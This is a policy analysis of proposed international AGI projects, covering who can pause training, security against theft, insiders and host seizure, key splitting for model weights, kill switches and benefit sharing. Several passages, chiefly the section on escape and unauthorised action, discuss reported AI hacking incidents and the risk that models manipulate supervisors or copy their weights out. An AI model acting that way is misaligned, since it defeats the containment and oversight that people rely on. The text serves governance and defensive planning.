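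The members would then depend on a contractor to tell them what its models could do, even though the contractor would probably want approval for its next training run. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that a project run by the US government alone get honest warnings by having one team look for weaknesses in the safety work and another only estimate risks. A joint project could staff both teams with people from several countries. It could also hire two companies and compare their reports, but the companies might race each other for the next contract.

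Merging the leading laboratories, as Brundage proposes, would bring the experts together and remove the main competitors. But it would leave few outsiders able to check the project's work, and the members could no longer threaten to hire a different team. Belfield warns that reducing perhaps four frontier projects to one could suppress different approaches to building AI. Companies would also resist a merger more than a contract, because a merger would end their independence.

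A contract or a merger could leave the same executives in charge of building the system. Forethought fears that a privately built AGI would be loyal to the company's chief executive, or that the chief executive could evade the board's control. Under Intelsat for AGI, the members would set rules against an AI loyal to one person or country. They would still need their own engineers to check that the contractor had followed them.

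### Who can stop it

MAGIC would stop by default if its researchers could not prove a model safe. Under Intelsat for AGI, deploying a model would require a major decision, but the list of major decisions does not include starting or pausing a training run. The United States could therefore decide alone whether to start or pause a run, unless the project's safety policy said otherwise. That policy would need two-thirds of the votes to pass, so the other members could insist that it let them pause training. They would also have kill switches for the data centres.

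Hastings-Woodhouse gives a much fuller account of how to stop a project. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have an hour to justify it to the audit and risk teams, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The US President could also order a halt, for example during a crisis with a rival country.

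A board of technical experts would decide whether to resume. A supermajority of the board would also have to approve each main step in a model's development, including starting training, using the model inside the project, and giving it access to more data or computers. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify how large the supermajority must be. Because it would be needed to continue the work rather than to stop it, a minority could halt the project. On a board of five that needed four votes to continue, any two members could do so.

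If work stops until the members agree, deadlock does little harm as long as nobody outside is catching up. But if some developers are evading the ban on outside development, one of them may overtake the project while its members argue. Deadlock is more dangerous in an emergency. If someone were copying the model's weights, for example, the project could not wait for member governments to consult their ministers.

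Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that letting any employee halt the work could allow sabotage, and an international staff would include people from countries with competing interests. Requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour would limit the damage. A joint project would also have to decide who would take over the President's power to order a halt. If every member government had it, the project would be easy to stop, but any one of them could threaten a halt to win concessions on other issues.

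### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield doubts that the United States would share formal control. He considers unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by funding, and concludes that each risks gridlock or a vote that the United States loses. He thinks Washington would more likely make the decisions itself after informing or consulting the other partners. Allies and companies would negotiate terms before joining, object if they were unhappy ("voice"), and leave if nobody listened ("exit"), terms Belfield borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman.

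His model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35 fighter. The United States led it with one main contractor, and its allies joined in three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and how soon it got the aircraft. The programme shows that allies will pay for an advanced weapon they do not control, although it became notorious for delays and rising costs.

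The members would be the United States and allied democracies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth. Unlike Intelsat for AGI, the partnership would include Taiwan from the start. The partners would begin by ordering the next generation of AI chips, because companies would already have bought the current one. They would use the chips to train a single frontier model under strict testing, then decide whether to pay for a larger one. Belfield expects them to face this choice every one or two years, so they could build trust before spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

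If the plan worked, chipmakers would start selling their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership for a time. Private companies could still legally train large models, but they would struggle to get the chips. They could instead join the partnership, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's existing ones. The partnership could therefore become a near-monopoly without a formal ban.

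Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. It ranks second for security, behind the national project, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and he says researchers have reached no consensus on them.

Being able to leave may also protect allies less than Belfield suggests. At first, the United States would need Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian factories and money from its allies, so a threat to leave would matter. The allies could try to build a rival project, though Belfield doubts that Japan and South Korea would risk losing American military protection. But he expects the computers to be in the United States under American security. Once the project had trained a powerful model, an ally that left would lose access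 to it, and the United States would keep the computers. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but Belfield notes that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

Belfield would keep China out. He considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because the technology has military uses and the risk of spying would be too high. He would use export controls to keep advanced chips from China, but he argues that a project with many partners would struggle to hide a training run or prepare a surprise attack. The project could also show China parts of its risk assessments and perhaps admit inspectors.

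China might not find this very reassuring. By Belfield's own account, a country that could not win the race would have to accept American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten to escalate, possibly with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. China might also keep racing, since its leading company may be only months behind. Forethought lists racing and conflict among the dangers of leaving China out. MAGIC would be the best answer to this problem if China joined, but its supporters would first have to persuade the two leading powers to give up their separate programmes.

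### Multi-sovereign deterrence

A proposal called multi-sovereign deterrence would give many countries the power to stop AI development. It builds on the idea that states can threaten to sabotage any attempt to dominate AI, and so deter one another from trying. An international organisation open to all countries would move most of the world's frontier computing power into a few remote facilities. It would use advanced AI for only a few purposes, such as making AI safer and defending against its misuse.

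The organisation's executive would have strong powers so that it could act quickly, though a parliament could dismiss it. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six European countries placed those industries under a common authority after the Second World War. Once the situation was stable, countries would regain control of more computing power, which they could use for approved purposes under the organisation's monitoring.

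A large enough minority of members could impose a pause against the organisation's wishes or switch off its computers. The proposal gives 30% as an illustration, or 6 members out of 20. If the organisation became dangerous, a country acting alone could destroy the facilities with missiles, which is one reason for building them far from cities.

The low threshold would make it hard for a few powerful members to protect a reckless project. It would also let a minority delay safe work to win concessions elsewhere, and governments that expected this might not join. Only countries with suitable weapons could launch missile strikes, and a strike on American or Chinese soil could start a war even if the treaty allowed it. The plan would also require the leading powers to give up far more than Intelsat for AGI would, because they would have to put most of their frontier computers under international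 control.

### Can several governments keep a monopoly in check?

The danger of giving one project so much power is clearest in an extreme case that Forethought describes. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might be able to disarm other countries, automate almost the whole economy and stop anyone else from catching up. Whoever had the final say over the AI's instructions would in effect govern the world.

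The project could end up governing the world only if AI progresses rapidly, and nobody can yet predict whether it will. In a footnote to Forethought's note on Intelsat for AGI, the author says they have become more hesitant about an international project because a burst of self-improvement driven by software alone now seems likely to have a smaller effect. The author also thinks it more likely than before that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI do what people want. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a monopoly. But even a project that fell well short of governing the world could give its leaders powerful tools for surveillance and war.

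Supporters reply that several governments would check one another. Each would fear domination by the others, so it would demand safeguards before joining. If one country later became authoritarian, the rest could oppose it. This is a good reason to prefer a joint project to one run by a single government, provided that the other members have enough power to restrain that country.

In Belfield's partnership, allied governments would have no formal power to restrain the United States. Intelsat for AGI would give them some, but less than you might expect with nine founding members. An American president who wanted to deploy a dangerous model would need the support of five allied governments, but could pressure them one at a time, and several of them rely on American troops for their defence. The president might not need their votes to train the model, because training is an ordinary decision.

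A coalition could also weaken outside checks on the project. Forethought points out that other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips. A coalition would have more military power and could control the whole chip supply chain. It might make its members safer from one another, but everyone else would have less protection from them.

Leaving development to competing companies would spread power more widely as long as none pulled far ahead. If one did, its government could regulate it or take it over, which is harder to do to a project that several governments own. But companies would continue to race, and the government that took over the winner might control advanced AI alone. Forethought therefore tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies, but worries about its bureaucracy and how untested it would be.

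Forethought would also make the arrangement temporary. The members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then they would know more about the technology and could use it to help design the rules. But the United States could veto any amendment, and after several years of leading the project, it would have little reason to accept a smaller role. The draft treaty does not specify what would happen if the members failed to agree. Half the project's computers would also be on American soil, so if the other founders blocked a deployment, they would still need the US government to respect that decision.

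## Security against theft, insiders and member states

A joint project would have to protect its models against four threats. Outside spies or criminals might copy the model weights. A staff member might pass secrets to a government, including the government of a member state. The country hosting the computers might seize them. And the AI might act without permission, or copy itself onto machines the project did not control. A defence against one threat may do little against another. Armed guards keep out thieves, for example, but a host government can order them to let its people in.

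### Theft from outside

Model weights attract thieves because they cost far less to use than to produce. RAND (2024) cites reports that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who had such a model could run it without the owner's restrictions for less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked, and the leak could not be reversed.

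RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should usually defeat. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop organised criminals and insiders, and level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence services. Level 5 should withstand the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND also identified 38 methods of attack and estimated which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study.

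An exclusive project would probably need level 5, because it would hold the only legal frontier models, which every major intelligence service would want. Nobody appears to have published an independent rating of the leading developers on this scale in 2025 or 2026. In 2024, RAND thought that if AI advanced quickly, developers would need to invest far more in security than they seemed likely to.

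MAGIC would keep its models off the internet. RAND points out that a company cannot easily do this because its customers expect online access. Intelsat for AGI would have the same problem, since it would sell online access to countries that respected its limits.

A connected project could still restrict how fast data left the building. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries 100 million bits a second could send them out in about 22 hours. At a limit of one million bits a second, the theft would take 93 days, yet the connection could still carry about 20,000 words of answers every second. The delay would give security staff a chance to notice the theft. The limit would not stop a thief from collecting the answers and using them to train an imitation, or from carrying the weights out on a disk.

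Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's view that, without a government's help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. An American project could ask the American security services for that help. In a joint project, the agencies best able to help would belong to one or two powerful members, and those agencies would learn how the defences worked. The other members would depend on them to keep everyone out, including the agencies' own colleagues.

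The protection would also have to last, because MAGIC might have to wait 20 years for a proof of safety. Over that time, a 1% annual chance of theft adds up to about 18%, and a 10% annual chance to 88%. MAGIC would have less to lose in the meantime than Intelsat for AGI, because its general models would be no stronger than ones that already existed. Its methods might be more dangerous secrets than its models, and they are harder to protect.

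### Insiders working for a member state

Hausenloy and colleagues would guard MAGIC with biometric locks, video surveillance and patrols. They would also vet its scientists and divide them into compartments. They cite nuclear facilities as a precedent for monitoring employees' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections.

The Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, has been cited as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. It hid its purpose from the public but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. The Americans had relied on Britain to vet him. Later, a scientist took centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company, to Pakistan. A joint project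 would have to trust many governments' background checks or investigate everyone itself, which some members might see as spying on their citizens.

Model weights are easier to keep from insiders than the model's design. Most researchers need to use a model but don't need to read the whole weights file, so the project can give them an interface that lets them query the model without being able to copy it. RAND also expects the large size of the weights to make unauthorised copying easier to notice. The design is much smaller, and an engineer could remember it.

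*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's approach to this kind of knowledge and identifies 44 methods of attack. A spy might learn a valuable technique from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The technique could also weaken the ban by letting a country train a stronger model within the compute limit.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider dividing knowledge into compartments the most important defence, because someone who knows only part of a method cannot give away all of it. They define five levels of security. The first two mostly extend ordinary good practice at companies, and the third adds formal classification of secrets and checks on suppliers. The top two, which are meant to protect knowledge from the most capable states, could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits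 on travel, communication and remote work. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

These demands conflict with a concession in the MAGIC proposal. Hausenloy and colleagues think the computers could be in one place while the researchers work remotely. If foreign intelligence services are the main worry, the researchers would probably have to move to the site, and some of the best would refuse.

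Compartments also make safety work harder. A scientist who cannot see another team's work may not notice that it has made her own safety test useless. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that secrecy may slow safety research, but they would still have MAGIC check its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries.

### Seizure by the host country

Under Forethought's proposal, Intelsat for AGI, half the project's computers would be in the United States. Forethought worries that the American government might take full control of the data centres once the project had built AGI. As technical safeguards, it proposes encrypting the weights so that no member could unlock them alone and fitting the data centres with kill switches.

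Forethought would, if technically feasible, give each of the nine founders part of the encrypted weights and require six of them to agree before anyone could use the model. A practical way to do this is to encrypt the weights with a short digital key and split the key using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose, for example, that the key is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The project chooses a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each member one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine a line, so any two members can draw the line and find the 7. A member with one point could draw a line from it to any number on the axis, so that point alone does not reveal the key.

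For nine shares with six needed, the project would use a curve with six unknown numbers, where k is the key:

y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder would receive one point on the curve. Six points are enough to find all six numbers, including k. With the special arithmetic that real systems use, five points give no information about k.

Any four founders could therefore keep the model locked by refusing to provide their shares. The United States could not unlock it with only four allies, but any six of the other eight founders could unlock it without the United States. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 exclude the United States. The United States could block deployment under the project's voting rules, so the lock would allow six members to do something the treaty prohibited.

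The United States would probably ask for a second lock with its own key, so that unlocking the weights would require the United States and five of the other eight founders. This would match the rule for major decisions. It would also let the United States deny everyone else the model by destroying its key.

Splitting the key also makes theft harder. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a thief has a 20% chance of obtaining each of the nine shares, and success with one does not affect the others.

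| Shares needed | Refusals that keep the weights locked | Thief's chance of getting enough shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 87% |
| 5 | 5 | 2% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.00005% |

Requiring more shares protects the weights better but gives a reluctant member more power. If the project needed all nine, one lost share could make the model unusable for good. Theft would be more likely than the table shows if all nine governments stored their shares with the same faulty software.

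The lock protects the weights only while they are in storage. A computer has to calculate with the weights to answer a question, so it needs them unencrypted. Training exposes them for much longer, because thousands of chips keep changing the weights and the founders cannot lock the model until it is finished. If those chips were in Virginia, American officials could copy the unencrypted weights from the running machines and then use the model no matter how many founders refused to provide their shares.

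Some chips can keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the processor, which might stop a dishonest technician. But a government would have more time and better tools for opening the chips, and it might force the company that designed them to help. The project could instead run different parts of a model in different countries, so that no country had all of it. The parts would then have to exchange data constantly over long distances, which would make training very slow.

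The kill switches have a similar weakness. They have to work even when the host is trying to disable them, whatever the treaty says about who may order a shutdown. If a switch depends on an "off" signal, the host can cut the cable that carries it. A better design would make the chips stop unless the founders regularly renewed their permission, so that cutting the cable would shut the chips down. To keep them running, the host would then have to alter the chips themselves.

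Even a working switch would stop only the machines connected to it. Officials who had already copied the weights could run them in a commercial data centre. The switches would be most useful during training, when the host still needed the project's computers to finish the model.

Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to the switches, but does not specify whether one country could use them alone. If it could, and each of the nine founders had a 2% chance per year of causing a needless shutdown through a mistake or a hacked switch, the project would have a 17% chance of at least one each year. Requiring two countries to act together would cut this to about 1% at most. Under that rule, the United States would have to win over or intimidate seven of the other eight founders to keep the machines running.

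MAGIC would deal with the problem by choosing a neutral host. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore because it has technical expertise, stable politics and good relations with both the United States and China. Singapore would have little to gain by seizing a laboratory that it could not defend, but it might also be unable to protect the laboratory from a larger country. Electricity could also become a problem. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 would use five gigawatts, which is most of Singapore's average consumption. MAGIC would start with much smaller models, but it might need a different site if it moved on to the largest ones.

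### Escape and unauthorised action by the AI

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their AI models had hacked other organisations, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*.

About 400 scientists responded on 13 October with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. The letter had 499 signatories by 19 October, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

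The signatories recommend that organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks adopt much stronger containment at once, and at first keep these models disconnected from the internet by default. They also recommend that an international body set standards for containing models that need more outside access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a record of them, and the reports would eventually become public.

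CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* applies the first recommendation to frontier models in general, but the letter limits it to models that can carry out cyberattacks. The scientists do not ask for a joint laboratory or a ban on rivals. Their international body would not build AI, so it would be closer to an inspectorate than to MAGIC, although a joint project could follow its standards.

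Governments have not agreed that they need such a body. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he and his G7 counterparts had discussed a "technology stability board" to evaluate models. Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the European Commission, told Reuters that the EU's existing AI law was enough to deal with the risk of rogue systems.

The experts also disagree about what went wrong. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign and mainly blames engineering failures. Aviv Nahum, the head of a security company, called the incidents "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). The signatories partly agree, saying the incidents may be evidence of both careless security and models whose behaviour people cannot predict. A well-run joint laboratory could prevent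 most escapes if carelessness was the main cause. But if the models' own goals were, better procedures might work only until the models became capable enough to get around them.

Disconnecting a model from the internet removes its easiest way out, but people still have to use what it produces. A scientist might carry a program written by the model out of the building and run it on a connected computer. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful model might manipulate the people supervising it, or copy its weights to outside machines before its training finished. Isolation also limits what members can gain. A disconnected model can suggest a drug, but it cannot run a company's accounts or order its supplies. The signatories advise matching a connected model's freedom to act to how well people can predict its behavior, which is currently not very well.

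Members would need to hear quickly about an escape or a theft. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that the United States set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to its top officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 1979, any official could write a warning, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. A joint project would be unwise to give a host country's intelligence service the same control, because the host might want to hide an embarrassing escape or might have committed the theft itself.

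### Wide membership and secrecy

Secrets become harder to keep with each new member that receives them. Suppose nine governments each held a full copy of the weights so that they could check the project's safety proofs themselves. If each copy had an independent 20% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. Forethought concedes that an international project might be harder to secure than an American one. Limiting the founders to nine reduces the problem but leaves most countries outside. Forethought hopes to weaken those countries' motive for stealing by giving them a share of the profits.

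Most of MAGIC's members would have no access to its research, so they would need another way to find out whether the project was safe. Publishing reports of containment failures, as the scientists recommend, would help without revealing how to build the models. The reports might show spies weaknesses in the defences, so the project would have to fix each fault before reporting it. MAGIC's secrecy rules would also need an exception for these reports.

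Employees also need a safe way to raise concerns inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel in which a representative speaks for the employee, who stays anonymous, and someone has to resolve the concern, not just record it. In a joint project, officials from several countries could run the channel together, which would make it harder for any one government to suppress a warning. But they would all need access to secret information, so each would be another person a spy could recruit.

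Putting the work in one place can reduce the risk of theft. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of losing their weights, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them did. A single project would therefore be safer even if its risk were 30%. It could also spend its whole security budget on one site.

But spies who had divided their efforts among five companies could all concentrate on the one project, and a successful theft might do more harm. If the project were exclusive and had moved ahead of existing AI, the thief would have the only rival to its model, whereas a model stolen from one of five close competitors is not much better than what the other four already have. A single site is also easier to destroy. A small network of laboratories could keep working after an attack on one of them, but each would need the same guards, vetting and isolation, and the links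 between them would give spies another way in.

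## How the benefits would be shared

The more tightly a project guards its models, the less it can share with the countries that support it, but those countries would still expect something in return for giving up the right to build such models themselves. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. For an exclusive project, scientific discoveries and model weights need to be considered separately from other benefits, because the project could not take them back once shared.

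### Five kinds of benefit

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines a public good as something that is available to everyone and that people can use without leaving less for others. The project's discoveries would come close to meeting this definition if it published them. The other benefits differ from a public good in ways that affect how useful they would be for enforcing a ban.

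| Benefit | Does one country's use leave less for others? | Main danger of misuse | Can the project withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific results | No | Some findings could help make weapons | Only results it has not yet released |
| Access to a model through a controlled service | A little, since each answer takes computing time | Users may get round the safeguards | Yes, at once |
| Computing time | Yes | Training a forbidden model | Yes, if the project keeps the chips |
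| Profits | Yes | Paying for a secret AI programme | Only future payments |
| Model weights | No | Removing the safeguards or training the model further | No |

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives two examples of how much it can matter whether a discovery is shared. In the 1600s, a family of London surgeons invented obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business. In 1959, a Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use it without paying royalties. Sharing the design did not make Volvo's own customers less safe. A new drug formula can likewise be shared without becoming less useful to those who already have it, although patients also need factories to make the drug and clinics to prescribe it.

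A controlled service lets people send questions to a model that stays on the project's computers. The project can block dangerous requests, limit how much each country uses and cut off a country that breaks the rules. But Ho and colleagues warn that restricting access can prevent people from developing socially valuable uses. The service is least useful where few people are online. In 2023, only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues cite.

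Computing time is scarcer, because a chip running Kenya's work cannot run Peru's at the same time. If the chips stay in the project's data centres, its staff can check what kind of work each country is running and stop a forbidden training run. If the project shipped chips abroad, it would need inspectors or controls built into the hardware to do this.

Money is the most flexible benefit. A government could spend it on AI or on clean water, whichever its people needed more. Model weights would give a country the most independence, since it could run the model without anyone's permission. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. An exclusive project would therefore have little reason to release the weights of its strongest models.

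*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an AI agreement by how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning the AI race. By that test, sharing model weights or chips with a possible rival is risky. A cancer drug would barely help a state race, and money would help only to the extent that the state could buy chips with it.

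Any choice of benefit involves a trade-off between enforcing the ban and keeping recipients independent of the project. If the project can withdraw a benefit, the threat of losing it helps enforce the ban, but recipients depend on the project's goodwill. Making the benefit permanent removes that dependence but gives recipients no reason to keep obeying.

### MAGIC: discoveries first, economic gains later

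MAGIC could give its early discoveries to every member because, as Hausenloy and colleagues point out, passing information to one more country costs little or nothing. Any later profits from general systems would be harder to divide. The paper calls for a mechanism for sharing them equitably but gives no formula.

Starting with discoveries is sensible, because nobody has to lose for someone else to gain. But it gives states a weak reason to join. If MAGIC published a cure for a cancer, countries outside the treaty could use it too. To reserve the cure for members, MAGIC would have to keep the method secret or enforce patents against outsiders, and people the cure could have saved would die.

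Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's moral argument makes that second course hard to defend. They hold that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. One of their five arguments rests on human rights and is strongest for essential goods. For example, if a drug is the only way to prevent many deaths in an epidemic, the need for it usually overrides its owner's right to exclusive control. Withholding such a drug as a sanction would punish patients for their government's decision to train a model.

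MAGIC could reasonably share medicines with everyone and reserve commercial services for countries that followed the rules. But in its early years it would have few such services, so it would have to rely on its export controls on chips to punish a member that cheated.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as a precedent that let developing countries obtain medicines richer countries had developed. It is an awkward precedent because TRIPS mainly requires countries to protect patents, and poorer countries had to fight for a clear statement that they could override drug patents to protect public health. MAGIC's founders would do better to settle who owns its discoveries before it makes any, as the members of the fusion project ITER did by agreeing to share intellectual property.

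### Intelsat for AGI: a package for countries in good standing

Forethought is much more specific about what countries in good standing would receive, even if they never joined. To be in good standing, a country must not have tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, and others must be able to verify this. It must also not have attacked member countries, through cyberattacks or otherwise.

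In return, a non-member country in good standing would receive part of the project's profits, cheap but restricted access to its models, and the right to trade in AI products. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty, and to give it a fair share of any resources that AI made newly valuable. A country that lost its good standing would lose all of these benefits. Members would also receive profits in proportion to their investment and could buy frontier chips, which the draft treaty does not offer to non-members.

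The ban would remove most of the competition that keeps the price of access down. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread through markets from those that someone deliberately shares. An exclusive project would close much of the market route, so countries would depend more on deliberate sharing. In early 2025, moderate use of one leading model through its developer's service cost about $18 a month. Dennis and colleagues calculate that this was about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly at the time, but Dennis and colleagues warn that further falls may depend on the market staying competitive.

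Forethought's summary of the plan promises "cheap" access, but the draft treaty guarantees only the ability to buy it. The treaty also doesn't list prices among the major decisions that need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could apparently set them alone. The treaty could protect poorer countries by capping the price at the cost of the computing, or by linking it to each country's average income. With income-based prices, the project would have to stop customers in rich countries from pretending to be in poor ones.

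Deciding whether a country is in good standing would need two-thirds of the votes, but the draft does not specify what happens when a vote falls short. If countries start in good standing, the United States could use its votes to protect a friendly government that cheated. If they have to earn that status, the United States could deny it to a country indefinitely.

The voters would also have a financial interest in the result. Suppose countries in good standing had 5 billion people in total, and one with 1.4 billion people lost its status. The remaining countries would divide the same 5% of profits among 3.6 billion people, so their population-based payments would rise by about 39%. It would be fairer to let an independent panel decide, and to hold the lost share in a separate fund until the country complied again.

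### What the dividend would be worth

Countries in good standing would divide their reserved 10% of the equity half equally and half by population. If there are N eligible countries with a combined population of P, a country with p people receives:

share of profits = 5%/N + 5% × p/P

If 100 countries with a combined population of 5 billion were eligible, a country of 50 million would receive 0.05% from the half shared equally and 0.05% from the half shared by population, or 0.10% in total. If the project distributed $1 trillion in a year, that country would receive $1 billion, or $20 a person. The next table gives the results for countries of other sizes.

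| Population | Share of profits | Payment from $1 trillion | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.051% | $510 million | $510 |
| 50 million | 0.10% | $1 billion | $20 |
| 200 million | 0.25% | $2.5 billion | $12.50 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.45% | $14.5 billion | About $10 |

Payments under the formula don't depend on need. On the same assumptions, Luxembourg, with about 700,000 people, would receive more than $700 a person, and Ethiopia, with about 130 million, would receive about $14. Forethought could correct this by weighting the payments towards poorer countries, though richer countries might then have less reason to comply.

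Twenty dollars was the price of a month of ChatGPT's standard paid subscription in January 2025. According to World Bank figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, and for them $20 would be about a week's income. But $20 is a small return on a technology that might take over much of the world's paid work. To pay $1,000 to each person in the country of 50 million, the project would have to distribute $50 trillion a year, roughly two-fifths of what the world economy now produces.

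Whether the dividend would be adequate compensation depends on whether a country has a national programme to give up. Most countries of 50 million people would receive $1 billion a year for agreeing not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP, which they could not afford to do anyway. They could still train smaller models. The offer looks good for them, at least financially.

The dividend looks much worse for a serious competitor. If China were eligible, it would receive about $14.5 billion, less than twice what the American chip designer Nvidia spent on research and development in its 2024 financial year. China would not give up its frontier companies for that. In the earlier two-state game, the dividend adds very little to the benefit of restraint for the state whose restraint matters most. Access to the project's models and to AI-related trade might be worth far more to China, and so might a believable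 promise about its security.

A smaller founding member would do better. If the eight divided their 15% equally, each would receive nearly $19 billion from $1 trillion of profit, although each would have to pay for its shares.

Governments may want to build their own capacity more than they want money. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before one international session on AI in 2026, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists four ways for a country to gain more control over AI: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two AI superpowers, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries. An exclusive project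 would make hedging hard because it would be the only source of the most advanced systems.

The threat of exclusion might give countries a stronger reason to join than the dividend, since losing AI-related trade could cost them far more than $20 a person. Dennis and colleagues say this kind of bargain could be coercive. A powerful state could restrict technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then present easing those restrictions as a benefit. A country might sign such a deal willingly and still be worse off than if nobody had proposed it.

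### Would the project keep paying?

States would give up their programmes at the start and receive most of the benefits later. By then, they might have lost the researchers and computers needed to restart them. The Intelsat for AGI treaty is interim, so its permanent replacement could change the shares around the time the project was strongest.

Similar promises have a poor record. Two of them became inconvenient to people who had the power to change them. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in foreign aid, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns and assigned any further profit to its non-profit parent, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract more investment.

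Patell and Guest analyse the closely related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They say rivals could doubt such a commitment because a penalty that deters a government today may do little to deter it once AI has made it far more powerful, and because a government with good intentions may change its mind or lose office.

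This reasoning also suggests that generous early payments would be weak evidence that a project will keep paying. A project that planned to stop once it was dominant would have just as much reason to pay at first, to keep other countries patient. A public promise adds some pressure, since breaking it would damage the project's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for keeping money promised to foreigners, and other governments might no longer be able to.

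Clear treaty terms would help as long as courts and public opinion still had some force. The Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, would have companies commit in advance to donating part of any extraordinarily large profits. Dennis and colleagues think companies would be more likely to keep such a promise if it were legally binding from the start. Intelsat for AGI could similarly set a minimum payment and have outside auditors check its accounts. Otherwise, it could reinvest all its profit or let a contractor keep most of it, and 10% of what remained might be nothing.

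An escrow would add a direct cost to breaking the promise. The project would place assets with a third party and get them back only if it kept its promise. If it owed the countries in good standing $100 billion a year and put $300 billion in escrow, defaulting would cost it as much as three years of payments. But if its profits, and therefore its payments, doubled every year, it would owe $400 billion in the third year alone, and losing the escrow would be cheaper than paying.

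The escrow would therefore have to grow with the project's profits. It could, for example, hold shares in companies that supply the AI industry, which would probably gain value as AI did. Dennis and colleagues discuss a public fund that would hold such shares and pay the dividends to people around the world. Whoever held the assets would have to keep them where the project could not take them, and the government of a country where the companies were based might still seize the shares.

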